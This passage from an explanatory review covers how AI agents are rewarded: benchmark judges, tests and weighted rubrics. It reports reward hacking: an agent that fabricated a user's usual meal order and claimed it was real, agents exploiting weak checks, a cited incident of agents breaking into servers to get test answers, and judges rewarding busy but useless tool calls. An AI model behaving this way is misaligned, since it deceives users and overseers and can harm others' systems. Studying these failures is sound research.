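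To test whether people could make these comparisons, two annotators independently chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs:

| Type of task | Pairs | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 |
| Recognising that no tool helps | 80 | 0.81 |
| Recovering from tool errors | 80 | 0.75 |
| Planning a complex task | 80 | 0.71 |

If the better trajectory is equally likely to come first or second, a kappa of 0.71 means two people agree on about 86 percent of pairs, and 0.86 means about 93 percent. Agreement was highest for unsafe requests, where the rubric has a simple rule that the worst lapse determines the score. It was lowest for planning, where annotators may have to weigh a forgotten subtask against several unnecessary tool calls.

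These are good results for comparisons, but they come from favourable conditions. The annotators had a rubric for each type of task. The model judges had removed pairs they couldn't agree on, which were probably hard for people too. The trajectories were short, with a median of nine turns, compared with an average of 55 steps in OSWorld-Pro. The kappas also measure agreement among the annotators, not with the models' labels.

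### Reward models and long trajectories

No reward model did very well on Plan-RewardBench. The best, Qwen-Plus, chose the better trajectory in just under 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A specialised model that gives each trajectory a single score came close, with 69 percent. The ranking changed with the type of task. GPT-5 did best on unsafe requests, with 85 percent, but got 46 percent on the hardest planning tasks, slightly worse than guessing.

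Accuracy was fairly stable for trajectories below about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several models did worse than chance. Models that read both trajectories together declined fastest, probably because they had to process twice as much text. But no single trajectory in the benchmark is longer than about 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can exceed 32,000 and the size of the drop is uncertain.

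When the researchers grouped the pairs by number of turns instead, accuracy rose from 58.5 percent for the shortest trajectories to 68.3 percent at 16 to 20 turns, then fell to 57.5 percent beyond 30. Very short trajectories may be hard because many come from tasks where the right decision is not to use a tool. The mix of tasks changes with length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

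Some of the errors would be dangerous in training. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that just answered the question. They also gave agents credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained on such judgements could earn more reward by looking busy. Judges also commonly rewarded an agent for finishing the original plan after the user had changed the request.

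A flawed judge can still be useful for choosing among a few attempts. In one test on a separate benchmark of tool use, an agent made four attempts at each task, and a reward model picked one. Picking at random gave a score of 49.3, picking with Qwen-Plus gave 55.1, and always picking the best attempt would have given 61.5, so the judge captured almost half of the possible gain. Unlike during training, the agent couldn't adapt to the judge's weaknesses.

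### Tests and rubrics as rewards

Programmers already write tests for software, which gives them an alternative that robot designers rarely have. A test runs the agent's code and shows whether it works, and the result can serve directly as a reward of 1 or 0. Podivilov and colleagues combine these tests with simpler checks, such as whether the agent changed files it should have left alone.

These checks are objective but narrow. An agent can pass them with a fragile shortcut or after skipping a step the user asked for. In one comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the checks in 28 of 32 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 26, but a model judge rated DeepSeek's final results at 73 out of 100 and Claude's at 94. The judge may sometimes be wrong, but its scores cover things the checks leave out, such as whether documentation is complete. A single result can also depend on luck. When the team ran the same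 agent five times on each of the 32 cases, it passed some attempts and failed others in 16 of them.

Tests can also reject good work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix faults in real software and pass if the project's tests succeed. OpenAI audited some of the benchmark's tests in February 2026 and found that many rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026). An agent trained on such a test would get no reward for a correct solution that the test's author hadn't anticipated.

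Rubrics can cover requirements that are hard to test with code, but somebody has to decide how much each item is worth. Hu and colleagues calculate the score as

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the agent met item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. In one of their tasks, an agent had to reorder the user's usual meal. It never looked at past orders. Instead, it put together a meal of its own and claimed that this was the usual one. It had found the restaurant and filled the cart, so it scored 0.83 although it had failed at the point of the task. If this score were the reward, making up the order would earn almost as much as looking it up.

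Rewarding only a perfect score would fix this case, but it would make rewards sparse again, since weaker agents almost never meet every item. A designer could instead give more weight to the correct order, but that again means choosing numbers by hand. Writing usable items also takes work. For *iOSWorld*, a language model drafted 175 tasks with rubrics, and people who tried them out had to correct 44. Some rubrics required things that couldn't happen in the apps.

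*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that agents exploit weak checks in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents may break into other companies' servers to get the answers to a test.

Hu and colleagues measured how weaker checks affect a trained agent. To teach a model to recover from its mistakes, they collected runs in which it repaired an error and kept those that an automatic checker accepted. Early versions of the checker mainly tested whether results were consistent with each other, so they could accept a total that matched a table even when both were wrong. The team fixed this by comparing results with those of a known correct run. They then tested the checks by inserting errors, such as a shifted date or a wrong amount, and dropped tasks where the checks caught fewer than half of them.

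They trained one model with these safeguards and another without them:

| Model | Recovered from an earlier mistake | Completed tasks from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Trained with safeguards | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without safeguards | 13.0% | 17.2% |

The model trained without safeguards looked better on the recovery test but was worse at ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues think it had learned to undo earlier work indiscriminately. This helps on a test where every run contains a mistake but hurts when the earlier work is correct.

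The experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards. The models learned by imitating accepted runs and didn't search for ways to increase a score, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would exploit these checks in reinforcement learning. Removing the safeguards changed the training tasks as well as the checks. The higher recovery rate amounts to about 15 more recoveries in 571 attempts, which could be due to chance.
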